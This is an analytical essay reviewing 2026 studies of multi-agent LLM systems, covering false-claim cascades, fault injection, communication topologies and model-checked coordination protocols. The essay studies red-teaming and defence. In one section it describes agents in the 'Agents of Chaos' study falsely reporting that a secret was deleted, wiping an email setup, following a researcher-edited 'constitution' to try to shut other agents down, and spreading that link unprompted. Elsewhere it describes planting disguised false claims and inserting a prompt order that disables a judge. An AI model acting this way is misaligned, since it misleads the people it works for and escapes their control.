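The experiments in *From Spark to Fire* are more informative than its threshold. In small teams of agents built with six popular frameworks, Xie and colleagues planted an out-of-date notice about a data source in one agent's standing instructions. In five of the six, every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had. The teams included agents assigned to review the work, but they did not reliably stop the spread.

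How far a planted claim spread depended heavily on the position of the agent that received it. In the two star-shaped systems, a claim planted in the central agent reached everyone. A claim planted in an outer agent reached 9.7% of the team in one system and 15.9% in the other, because the central agent usually did not adopt it.

The method behind these results makes agents look especially vulnerable, because it places a notice in an agent's standing instructions. The agent ought to trust those instructions, and it will repeat the notice in its messages as established fact. Xie and colleagues also tried inserting a bare false claim into an ordinary message. It rarely reached the finished product, except in MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the finished product in 77% to 100%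 of runs in five of the six systems, depending on the task, and in 32% to 52% of runs in the sixth, CrewAI.

Whether a false statement spreads therefore seems to depend on whether it looks like something the reader is supposed to comply with. Builder A's type definition has some of this authority without anyone having disguised it, because the file exists for other agents to use.

Xie and colleagues counted the rounds of contaminated work that existed before someone intervened, and found 1.0 when the intervention came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. They also argue that an error becomes harder to correct the longer it circulates, but the count shows only that there is naturally more contaminated work by the time of a later intervention. It does not measure whether agents also resist correction more strongly by then.

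They use the term "false consensus" for any claim that stays above a set level of adoption for several rounds, which is broader than the meaning used here. A chain in which each agent believed its predecessor would qualify, even though no agent had counted two copies of the claim as two opinions. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that errors propagate, but they provide little evidence of how often agents mistake repetition for confirmation.

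### Keeping a record of where each claim came from

If copied statements are the problem, one remedy is to record which ones are copies. Xie and colleagues built a program that intercepts every message between agents, splits it into single claims, and compares each one with a graph of confirmed claims. The graph also records which agent introduced each claim and what the claim depends on.

If a claim follows from confirmed ones, the program forwards it and counts it as confirmed too. If a claim contradicts them, the program returns it to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message, up to a fixed number of attempts. For claims that do neither, the program has three modes. The mode with the least checking forwards them labelled as uncertain and never counts them as confirmed, however often agents repeat them. The middle mode verifies those from influential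 agents, such as the one that combines the results. The strict mode verifies all of them.

Xie and colleagues tested this on three frameworks and averaged the results over bare and disguised claims. The table compares it with self-reflection, in which each agent rereads and revises its own message before sending it.

| Defence | Runs with no false claim in the final product | Runs that were also usable | Tokens per usable, clean run |
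|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim record, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim record, middle mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim record, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The mode that uses the fewest tokens, about 1.7 times as many as self-reflection, provides most of the benefit. The strict mode uses about 4.5 times as many and adds five percentage points. A rival defence replaced whole suspicious messages with a placeholder, which does far more damage than removing a single claim. It kept the false claim out in 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs produced anything usable.

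Detecting errors achieved almost nothing without the power to block them. When detection kept running but the step that holds back or returns a bad claim was removed, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. This version also used more tokens than the others in that comparison. Heng's shared allowance of command runs likewise held only once software enforced it.

The results depend on having a reference to check against. Xie and colleagues supplied a knowledge base they had built, and at least some of the tasks depended on a single fact that the agents could look up. A team writing new software has no such reference for most of its decisions. If Builder A's definition is the first mention of customer numbers, nothing in the record contradicts it.

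The record of confirmed claims can also contain errors. A small language model decides whether a new claim follows from those already confirmed. In a test on hand-labelled claims, one in five of the claims it approved did not follow. It approved few claims overall, so these made up only 2.3% of the unsupported claims. But the program adds each wrongly approved claim to the record and uses it to judge later claims, so it may reject true ones.

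### Breaking a team on purpose

Xie and colleagues planted one kind of fault, while other researchers have planted many. Engineers call this fault injection. Researchers use it because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* points out, some faults are too rare or too dependent on timing to wait for them to occur naturally.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems. MetaGPT wrote code in a fixed sequence of stages. Camel, a pair of agents, shopped on a simulated website. In Table-Critic, which answered questions about tables, a generator agent proposed an answer, a judge checked it, and a refiner corrected it if the judge objected. The researchers altered agents' instructions, rerouted messages, or had a language model rewrite an agent's output so that it still read well but was wrong. They ran each system with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3, an older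 and weaker model. The scores below are the share of normally solved tasks that a system could still solve with the fault present.

| Fault | System | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible false facts in an agent's output | MetaGPT | 45.3% | 23.3% |
| A plan that nobody could carry out | MetaGPT | 55.9% | 43.8% |
| Conflicting roles in an agent's instructions | Table-Critic | 79.3% | 91.1% |
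| An order to the judge to trust the generator, plus errors from the generator | Table-Critic | 6.3% | 70.6% |

In the last row, GPT-5's judge followed its instructions and let the wrong answers through. DeepSeek-V3's judge often checked the answers despite its instructions, which kept the task from failing. Jia and colleagues conclude that a model that follows instructions more faithfully can be worse at resisting bad ones.

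That conclusion is fair as long as one remembers that the bad instruction was in the judge's own system prompt, where the designer tells an agent its job, and did not come from another agent. GPT-5 obeyed what looked like an instruction from its designer, which is usually what people want, and the same obedience would help it follow a safety rule written there. When the errors were in another agent's output, as in the first row, GPT-5 resisted them better than DeepSeek-V3 did. The study also ran each task only once and compared only two models, which differ in many ways besides obedience. I would not infer from it that better models are more easily misled by other agents.

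The main lesson for someone building such a system is to be careful about where to put the check, because if a sentence in a prompt can turn the judge off, the check is only as safe as that prompt.

Jia and colleagues also report that a design with a loop, in which a judge can send work back, withstands over 40% of the faults that ruin a linear one. Part of their evidence is a planning fault that left MetaGPT with as little as 43.8% of its normal successes, while Table-Critic, which has a loop, kept more than 89%. A plausible reason is that a loop gives the system a second chance to notice the fault. However, MetaGPT was writing code and Table-Critic was reading tables, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the task. Loops also make λ larger than zero. Table-Critic's loop helps because the judge can object. When the judge was instructed to agree, GPT-5's score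 in the same loop fell to 6.3%.

Some faults did little harm. When the researchers duplicated messages, sent them in circles or delivered them to the wrong agents, MetaGPT still solved more than 93% of its usual tasks. Ordinary code in MetaGPT discards duplicates and filters messages by recipient, so the agents didn't have to detect these faults themselves. There is no such filter for false statements sent to the right agent.

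### Two weeks of trying to break agents

Fault-injection experiments show how a system responds to a particular error during a task that takes minutes. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents that ran for days. A team led from Northeastern University set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal assistant. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, files that served as its memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to deceive, overload or otherwise break them.

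The best-known episode is a conversation between two agents, Ash and Flux, that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A researcher who owned neither agent started it by telling each of them to reply whenever the other posted, and to end with a follow-up question. The agents did so, and also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other that nobody had asked for. Three earlier attempts to start a loop had produced nothing comparable between agents. In one, Ash watched some files for about three minutes, saw no more changes and stopped.

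The nine-day conversation was closer to livelock, a state in which agents keep acting but make no progress. It was not an error cascade, because no false claim spread. An instruction with no stopping condition caused it. The agents used few tokens, given that a single agent can use 60,000 in one research task. It is more troubling that nothing in the system would have ended the conversation.

One attempt failed to produce a lasting loop but is more relevant to false consensus. Flux saw its own earlier messages on Discord, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code so the two could compare. Ash worked out what was happening but did not step in, and Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes. An agent that can't recognise its own messages is poorly equipped to notice that three other agents are all repeating one source.

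Small errors grew in several cases, usually because a person kept pushing. A researcher emailed Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some back and forth, it wiped its whole local email setup with the researcher's approval and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the provider's server. The next day Ash published an account of this on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and an agent from outside the study put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. One agent's false report had led to another's false accusation, and no researcher directed the last step.

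In another case, Ash named six researchers in a public post without asking them. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as too little. Ash first offered to remove a name, then deleted records from its memory, and then agreed to leave the server. Its owner ended this with one message telling it to stay. The original mistake was minor, and the harm came from Ash's concessions.

In the clearest case of spread between agents, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" for the Discord server, stored at a web address where the researcher could keep editing it. The researcher later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in certain ways, such as trying to get other agents to shut down, and Ash did try. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

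The agents also stopped some manipulation attempts from spreading. A researcher asked one agent to broadcast a fake system update containing encoded instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the instructions, identified them as an attempt to extract data, and refused to post the update. In another case, an agent warned its colleague that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two worked out a shared policy for such requests.

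These cases show that such failures can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to measure failure rates. The participants were looking for failures, changed their approach when one did not work, and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before someone found that it worked in a new private channel. The eleven cases documented over two weeks could have come from a few dozen attempts or many hundreds, and ordinary users would have made different requests. Measuring a failure rate would require fixing the tasks in advance and counting every run, including those in which nothing goes wrong.

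## How communication structure changes the error rate

Kim and colleagues did fix their tasks in advance and count every run. Their 2026 revision tested a single agent and the four topologies described earlier: independent workers, a central orchestrator, all-to-all discussion and a hybrid. They used six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with known answers) and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withdrew one of the nine before the last two benchmarks were run, which left 260 combinations of model, topology and benchmark. All of them had the same tools and task prompts.

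### Six kinds of task

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team did the same tasks.

| Tasks (benchmark) | Single agent | Independent workers | Central orchestrator | All-to-all discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
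| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The best result was a relative gain of 80.8% on financial analysis, where success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The worst was a relative drop of 70.0% in Minecraft, where success fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the benchmarks and topologies, but results varied so widely that this average is almost useless to a designer.

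The traces show what causes the extremes. One Minecraft task is to make a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A team with an orchestrator split this into three assignments: one agent researched the recipe, one checked the inventory and one did the crafting. But looking up a recipe takes a moment and every agent can see the inventory, so assigning those steps to separate agents only added messages that used up tokens.

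In the finance traces, a single agent investigating a merger searched the news and then the company's official filings, and used up its turns without covering much. The orchestrator assigned regulatory news, the filings and the effects on operations to three separate agents, which didn't have to wait for each other's results, and then combined their findings.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) uses invented figures to compare sequential and parallel work. Suppose a job has three steps that must happen in order. Each step uses 100 tokens, and each handoff between agents uses another 45 for writing the message, reading it and inferring what it left out. One agent uses 300 tokens, while three agents in a relay use 390. In the parallel case, there are three separate 8-minute jobs, and assigning and combining them takes a team another 2 minutes. Three agents working in parallel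 finish in 10 minutes, while a single agent takes 24.

Difficulty alone does not explain the pattern, because financial analysis and Minecraft have almost the same complexity scores (0.407 and 0.419 on Kim and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1). The two benchmarks differ in whether their parts can be done separately.

The token budgets were less equal than the study's summary suggests. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every design. But teams with an orchestrator solved about as many tasks as single agents, with only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the matched budget covers reasoning but not messages. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra tokens. The losses in Minecraft are more telling because they occurred despite the extra tokens.

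### How well can one predict the best structure?

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a design's success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and several measures of coordination. On combinations held out of the fitting, the equation explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A simpler version with only capability, tools and number of agents explained about 36% (R² = 0.360). The coordination measures therefore add very little, which is less surprising given that each topology has the same values for them on every benchmark.

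Choosing the best structure is easier than predicting its score. The equation correctly identified the best structure for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice among five. However, those combinations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation predicted that the hybrid would do best for all three, but another team structure did better each time.

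Kim and colleagues' results only weakly support the rule most useful to a designer, that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They call it their most robust finding, but the statistics they cite belong to a different term in their equation. That term shows that designs score higher on tasks where single agents score higher, which is expected. The term that tests the rule, in which the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises, has a p-value of 0.105 after accounting for there being only six benchmarks.

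Kim and colleagues also report that the 45% rule held in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Their scores give the same figure, 15 of 16 cases, when the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. This comparison favours the rule when the single agent scored low, because the best of four noisy results will often beat one noisy result. They ran only 20 tasks per combination on these two benchmarks, because each task needs its own isolated computing environment, and a typical 95% confidence interval was ±20 percentage points. The +2% for independent workers on command-line work amounts to one extra solved task across all the models.

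The ceiling is still plausible, since a team has less to improve when one agent already succeeds. If it is real, teams should help on fewer tasks as models get better.

Comparisons between designs can also be misleading because, even with the same tools, a team may read more web pages than a single agent, and its higher score may come from the extra information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoided this by switching web search off. They had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, using five ways of coordinating agents. All the questions were settled after the model's training data ended. No difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But 100 questions can reveal only large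 differences, and a single forecast does not split into parts the way company research does, so this is weak evidence against the gains in finance.

### The factors of 17.2 and 4.4

The study's most quoted figures are that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times and that a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure does not mean that a team of independent workers fails 17 times as often as one agent, which the success rates in the same study rule out.

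Kim and colleagues define two error amplification factors. One is a ratio of task failures:

*A*(task) = *E*(team) / *E*(single)

where *E* is the share of tasks that fail. They put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The other is an estimate from traces, which they describe as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents. They say that it comes from an analysis of the tokens in the traces, but they give no formula, so a reader cannot recompute it from the paper. The 17.2 and 4.4 are values of this trace-based estimate.

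In the table below, the ratio of task failures follows from the average success rates.

| Design | Success rate | Ratio of task failures | Trace-based estimate | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 58% |
| All-to-all discussion | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 263% |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 515% |

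A short argument shows that 17.2 could not be a ratio of task failures here. Suppose each of *n* workers fails with probability *p*, and the team fails if any of them does. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances:

P(at least one fails) ≤ *p* + *p* + … + *p* = *np*

This is called the union bound. The sum can be too large, because it counts a run twice if two workers fail in it, but it can never be too small. If a single agent also fails with probability *p*, the ratio is at most *np*/*p* = *n*. The independent teams had three workers, so their ratio could not exceed 3.

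The bound holds even when workers tend to fail together, but it assumes that a worker is no more likely to fail than the single agent and that joining the outputs adds no errors. The first assumption may be false if the worker has a smaller budget. A cruder limit requires neither assumption. No team can fail more than 100% of the time, and the single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so the ratio could not exceed 1/0.534, or about 1.9, with any number of workers. A team could fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent only if the single agent failed on fewer than 6% of tasks.

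The trace-based estimate is puzzling in itself. It is supposed to measure work caused by coordination failures, and it is by far the highest for independent workers. But these workers never communicate with one another, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for them when sorting the errors in the traces by type. They also took only 58% more turns than a single agent. The estimate did not significantly predict success by itself once the equation included the other measures.

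Banu proves the bound of *n* and then describes 17.2 and 4.4 as ratios of team errors to single-agent errors. He was citing an earlier edition of the study, with 180 combinations, and he warns against putting the figures into his formulas. In the current edition, the ratio of team errors to single-agent errors is 1.1 to 1.3.

The remaining result is smaller and more believable. Independent workers failed about 18% more often than single agents, while the other three topologies failed about as often as single agents. All-to-all discussion did slightly better than the orchestrator, which reverses their order in the trace-based estimate.

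### Joining outputs without comparing them

Three independent workers do worse than one, which may seem odd because repeating work is one of the oldest ways to make a system reliable.

Errors get through because the collector joins the workers' outputs without comparing them. If two workers report the right revenue figure and the third reports a wrong one, all three figures go into the answer. The workers run in parallel but provide no redundancy, because the design doesn't use agreement or disagreement between them to catch mistakes.

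The workers' outputs scored 0.48 for similarity, almost as high as the 0.50 of agents in all-to-all discussion, so their work partly overlapped. A collector that took a majority vote could have used this overlap, but that would have been a different system with a different error rate. Kim and colleagues deliberately left out any comparison of the workers' outputs to isolate the effect of working in parallel, so their result is not evidence against voting.

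### What gets lost on the way up

An orchestrator can compare only what reaches it. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models how much that is. The team is a tree in which *N* findings, such as facts from web pages, enter at the bottom. Each agent receives *b* items and writes a summary for the agent above it, and each item survives into the summary with probability

*r*(*b*) = *C* / *b*ᵟ

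Here *C* is the chance that an item survives when it is the only one, and δ describes how quickly items get lost as more of them compete for attention.

If the tree has *k* levels and every agent handles the same number of items, then *N* = *b*ᵏ. A finding has to survive *k* summaries, which happens with probability (*C*/*b*ᵟ)ᵏ = *C*ᵏ/*N*ᵟ. Multiplying by the *N* findings gives the expected number that reach the top:

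*Y* = *C*ᵏ *N*¹⁻ᵟ

Adding levels changes only *C*ᵏ, and since *C* cannot be more than 1, an extra level never helps. Each agent has a shorter record and so loses less to crowding, but the finding passes through more agents, and their crowding losses multiply to the same total. This contradicts the common argument that teams help because each agent does better with a short record.

He estimated the constants from existing traces. In 600 runs of a research agent, He estimated δ at about 0.34. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57% of the time, which gives *C*. He also estimated from about 1,000 of Cemri and colleagues' traces that one assignment in 16 goes off target. With these estimates, a two-level team keeps about 54% of what one agent would keep. Given 100 findings, one agent reading everything would carry about 12 into its answer, and a two-level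 team about 6.

The 54% is a rough figure. He measured *C* between a search result and the same agent's next turn, but the model applies it to reports passed between agents. A result the agent read and rightly ignored also counts as lost. The formula also holds *N* fixed, but in the finance traces the team seems to have done better largely because it found more to begin with.

In He's model, a second level helps by protecting the orchestrator's record. A worker's record disappears when the worker finishes, but the orchestrator's lasts for the whole run, and so do any errors in it. If each item that enters the record is wrong with probability ε, the record is error-free after *m* items with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. At ε = 2%, an agent that reads 100 findings directly has a 13% chance of an error-free record, while an orchestrator that reads ten summaries has an 82% chance.

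This assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than one finding is. If workers pass on whatever they read, each summary is wrong with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, and the orchestrator's chance of an error-free record goes back to 13%. The second level protects the orchestrator only to the extent that workers filter out errors, and in the cascades described earlier they often did not. He acknowledges a different weakness, that the formula counts the whole task as failed if one item is wrong.

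Cost is a more reliable reason to add a level, because an agent rereads its record at every step, and a long record makes each step more expensive. By He's estimates, a two-level team delivers more than a single agent for the same money once there are about 400 findings. In his data from two coding tools, the median session had 22 tool results with one tool and 40 with the other, so most sessions were far too small for a second level to be worth its cost.

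### The checker in the middle

Banu's other bound covers an orchestrator that checks the workers. If the orchestrator catches a share *d* of their errors, the ratio of task failures is at most *n*(1 − *d*). With three workers that each fail 10% of the time, an unchecked team fails 27.1% of the time, and an orchestrator that catches half of the errors reduces this to 14.3%. The bound assumes that *d* is the same for every worker's errors, and the exact percentages also assume that workers fail independently.

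Kim and colleagues' traces also show that a checker catches some errors. The rate of logical contradictions was 9.1% with an orchestrator and 16.8% with independent workers, and the rate of failures to use earlier information was 8.3% and 24.1%, respectively. But teams with an orchestrator solved no more tasks overall than single agents did, so on average the checking roughly offset the harm from dividing the task.

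Both of Banu's figures leave out the orchestrator's own mistakes. If it spoils a share *q* of the results that would otherwise have been right, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

In the example, checking has no net benefit once *q* reaches 15%. An orchestrator that catches half of the workers' errors is therefore worth having if it ruins one good result in twenty, but not if it ruins one in five.

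The formula also ignores that an orchestrator that assigns the work can mislead every worker at the start, and counts only the damage its mistakes do to the final result. Xie and colleagues' star-shaped teams mostly resisted a false claim planted in an outer agent, but not one planted in the central agent.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues put faulty agents into teams and found hierarchies more robust than flat groups of peers. The study predates every model that Kim and colleagues tested, so it is mainly of historical interest. Kim and colleagues' newer results don't show the same advantage. Teams with an orchestrator succeeded about as often as teams in which every agent communicated with every other. But these experiments included no planted faults, and oversight may help more when an agent is unreliable.

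A weak orchestrator seems to be less harmful than a corrupted one. Kim and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus to test teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did slightly better than weak workers under a strong one (42% against 37% with Claude models, for example). Each team did 100 tasks, so differences of two to five points could easily be chance, but they don't support reserving the best model for the orchestrator.

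On this evidence, a central checker is worth having when the work has to be divided anyway and the main risk is that a worker makes a careless mistake. It is a poor choice as the only check because it can miss its own errors. If the orchestrator wrongly tells both builders that customer numbers are integers, it will probably approve a program that treats them as integers. Running the finished program on a real customer number would expose the error.

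## Checking an interaction protocol for deadlock before it runs

A test run that exposes a wrong type definition can still miss the builders' deadlock. The deadlock occurs only if each builder takes its first lock before the other has taken its second, so testing finds it only by chance.

Model checking removes the dependence on luck. A designer writes the protocol as a state machine, which lists the states the system can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another, and also writes down the properties the system should have. A model checker, which is an ordinary program, then tries every possible step from every state it reaches and reports any sequence of steps that breaks a property. (The "model" here is the state machine, not a language model.)

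### The states two builders can reach

A state of the builders' system records each agent's progress, who holds each lock, and which messages are waiting. For simplicity, this example omits the integrator and the messages and gives each builder three steps. Builder A locks the library, locks the type file, then compiles and releases both. Builder B does the same but locks the type file first.

| Event | Holder of the library | Holder of the type file |
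|---|---|---|
| Start | nobody | nobody |
| Builder A takes the library | Builder A | nobody |
| Builder B takes the type file | Builder A | Builder B |
| Builder A asks for the type file and waits | Builder A | Builder B |
| Builder B asks for the library and waits | Builder A | Builder B |

Each builder has done none, one, two or all three of its steps, which gives 16 combinations. Three are impossible because both builders would hold the same lock. The system can reach the other 13. In 12 of these, either some builder can take another step or both have finished. In the remaining one, each builder holds one lock and needs the other. A model checker would report this deadlock and the two steps that lead to it.

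If each step were equally likely to come from either builder, half of all runs would end in this deadlock. In practice, Builder A may take its locks a second apart while Builder B starts a minute later, in which case testing is unlikely to find the deadlock. The checker still finds it because it ignores how long each step takes.

The usual remedy is a fixed lock order. If both builders must take the library before the type file, the system has 12 reachable states and none of them is a deadlock. Whoever gets the library first can also get the type file, because the other builder is waiting for the library and holds nothing.

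The same rule works for any number of agents and locks. Number the locks, and let each agent take them only in increasing order. In a circular wait, each agent holds one lock and waits for another that the next agent in the circle holds. Every agent is waiting for a higher number than any it holds, so going round the circle would give

ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ < … < ℓₖ < ℓ₁

which is impossible. The argument covers only locks, however. Suppose Builder A holds the library while it waits for a message from Builder B, and Builder B needs the library before it can send that message. They are in deadlock over a single lock, and no ordering of locks will help.

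The number of states grows quickly with the number of agents. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise in computer science, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat, so the forks act as locks. When Xia and colleagues checked protocols for this problem, three philosophers gave 336 states, five gave about 17,000 and seven gave 867,000, an increase of about seven times for each extra philosopher. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this growth a common limitation of model checking.

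### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, such as two builders holding the library at once. Freedom from deadlock is also a safety property, because a deadlock is a state the system must never reach. A finite sequence of steps is enough to show that a safety property fails.

A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as the integrator linking the program. No finite sequence of steps can refute it, since the good thing might still happen at the next step. To refute it, the checker has to find a loop that the system could repeat forever without the good thing happening.

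A protocol needs both kinds of property. If the builders keep asking each other whether to start and neither takes a lock, they satisfy every safety property mentioned so far but never produce a program.

Engineers often write state machines and properties in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems in which several things happen at once. Amazon has reported using TLA+ to find subtle bugs in its storage services DynamoDB and S3 (*ALIAS*, 2026). The language's model checker, TLC, examines a finite version of a system, such as one with a fixed number of agents. A separate tool handles machine-checked proofs for systems with infinitely many states (*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, 2026).

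Few people can write TLA+ well, and a designer who wants three agents to compile some modules is unlikely to learn it just for that. Language models are not reliable at it either. *TLA-Prover* (2026) cites a test of 25 open-weight models in which, on average, 8.6% of attempts passed the TLC model checker. But writing a correct protocol is much harder than checking one, and the checker's output shows exactly what went wrong. Xia and colleagues built their system, TraceFix, around this difference.

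### From a task description to a checked protocol

TraceFix begins with a plain-English description of a task. Claude Opus 4.6 reads it and lists the agents, the locks, the message channels, and the labels that messages on each channel may carry. Xia and colleagues call this list a topology. An ordinary program checks that the list is consistent, so that no channel leads to an agent missing from the list.

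Claude then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary program code and that a tool translates into TLA+. Where an agent has to make a decision, Claude lists the options and leaves the choice open. For example, a reviewer may either approve a paper or ask for revisions, and TLC follows both branches. The result therefore doesn't depend on what the reviewer decides, as long as it picks one of the listed options. This makes it possible to verify a protocol for language models even though nobody can predict their decisions.

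TLC searches for violations of four main properties:

- No two agents hold the same lock.
- The agents never reach a deadlock.
- No agent finishes while still holding a lock.
- No message is left unread when all the agents have finished.

If a property fails, TLC returns the sequence of steps that broke it. Claude reads the sequence, edits the agents' steps, and submits them again. (Some other methods, such as session types and the charts in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), instead allow only protocols that cannot deadlock.)

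In one draft, a developer agent took the code repository and then asked for the build server, while a test-running agent took the build server and then asked for the repository. TLC found the circular wait. Claude removed it by changing the steps so that the developer never needs the build server and the test runner never needs the repository, rather than by imposing a lock order.

Once a protocol passes, TraceFix copies each agent's steps word for word into that agent's instructions, along with the channels and locks it may use. A runtime monitor checks every attempt to send, receive, lock or unlock, and rejects any that involves a channel, lock or label not on the list. The agents can use their other tools freely.

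### Which drafts failed, and why

Xia and colleagues wrote an easy, a medium and a hard task for each of 16 settings, including software teams, hospitals and chip factories. Claude's first draft passed TLC in 30 of the 48 tasks, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. TLC usually ran in less than a second. The whole process took about ten minutes and cost about $4.33 per task, mostly for Claude's work.

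All nine tasks that used only locks passed at the first attempt. They included dining philosophers with seven agents, but passing that task is weak evidence of skill because the problem and its solution are in many textbooks. Of the 13 hard tasks that involved messages, 12 needed repair. Only two easy tasks needed repair, and one was the builders' task, although Xia and colleagues describe its lock order as straightforward and it has just 254 states.

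Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks, five with searches that were too slow to finish, three with syntax errors and one with unread messages. In seven of the deadlocks, an agent committed to waiting for one particular message before it knew which message would come. The repair made it wait for whichever arrived first.

In six others, a central agent stopped while other agents still needed it. In one task, which was to write a long survey paper, four researcher agents each write a section, a data analyst makes their figures, a reviewer comments, and an editor assembles the paper. In Claude's first draft, the analyst stopped after it had served each researcher. TLC found a 97-step sequence that ends in deadlock. The reviewer asks researcher D for revisions, and D requests new figures from the analyst, which has already stopped and will never read the request. D waits for the figures,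 the reviewer waits for D's revised section, and the editor waits for the reviewer.

The analyst's steps work if the reviewer accepts every section the first time, so a test with a lenient reviewer would pass. A failed tool call can cause the same problem by making a worker send a message twice to an agent that counts messages. The fix was to have the analyst stop counting and continue until each researcher had reported being finished. The reviewer had a similar bug, which needed a second fix. TLC then searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

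### Running the checked protocols

A checked protocol is useful only if agents follow it, so Xia and colleagues ran the tasks in simulated workplaces with two small OpenAI models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano. They compared four arrangements, injecting zero, one or two tool faults per run and repeating each combination three times, for a total of 3,456 runs.

In the monitored arrangement, the agents had the checked steps in their instructions, and the monitor rejected any action that was not one of those steps. A second group had the same instructions and tools but no monitor. Under strict mediation, a mediator handled all locks and messages for the agents, so they could not break the rules. The last group had only a shared chat room, without locks or a protocol. The table gives the results for gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per row.

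| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Average share of objectives met | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 81.5% | 89.4% | 8.8% |
| Instructions only | 69.7% | 86.2% | 21.1% |
| Strict mediation | 44.7% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Free chat | 29.3% | 75.0% | 32.6% |

Strict mediation had the fewest deadlocks, but more than half of its runs did not meet every objective. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which cannot adapt when a tool fails unexpectedly. If a compilation fails for a reason the protocol does not cover, a monitored agent can try something else, but a mediated agent has no permitted move that would help. The mediated runs still met 78.4% of their objectives on average, which is consistent with doing most of the work and stalling near the end.

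Tool faults may not be the whole reason. Xia and colleagues report that the ranking of the arrangements was stable across fault levels, which suggests that mediation ranked lower even when they injected no faults. Whatever the cause, the result is a practical example of safety without liveness.

In free chat, 61.2% of tool calls conflicted with another agent's use of a resource. These agents had neither locks nor a protocol, so the comparison shows that they needed some kind of coordination, but not that it had to be verified.

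The monitor's effect is more surprising, because the deadlocks in the survey and build tasks all involved the order of steps, which the monitor doesn't check. It rejected 1,354 attempts over the 432 runs, or about three per run. A plausible explanation is that a rejected agent gets the error immediately. Without the monitor, it might send a mislabelled message and then wait for a reply that no other agent has a cue to send.

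With the weaker gpt-5-nano, the monitored and mediated systems met about 15 percentage points fewer objectives, while the instructions-only and chat-room systems met 30 to 36 points fewer. Enforcement probably explains the difference, because only the monitored and mediated systems had it. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with preventing some of the loss, but the instructions-only agents had instructions derived from the same protocol and declined about as much as the chat-room agents.

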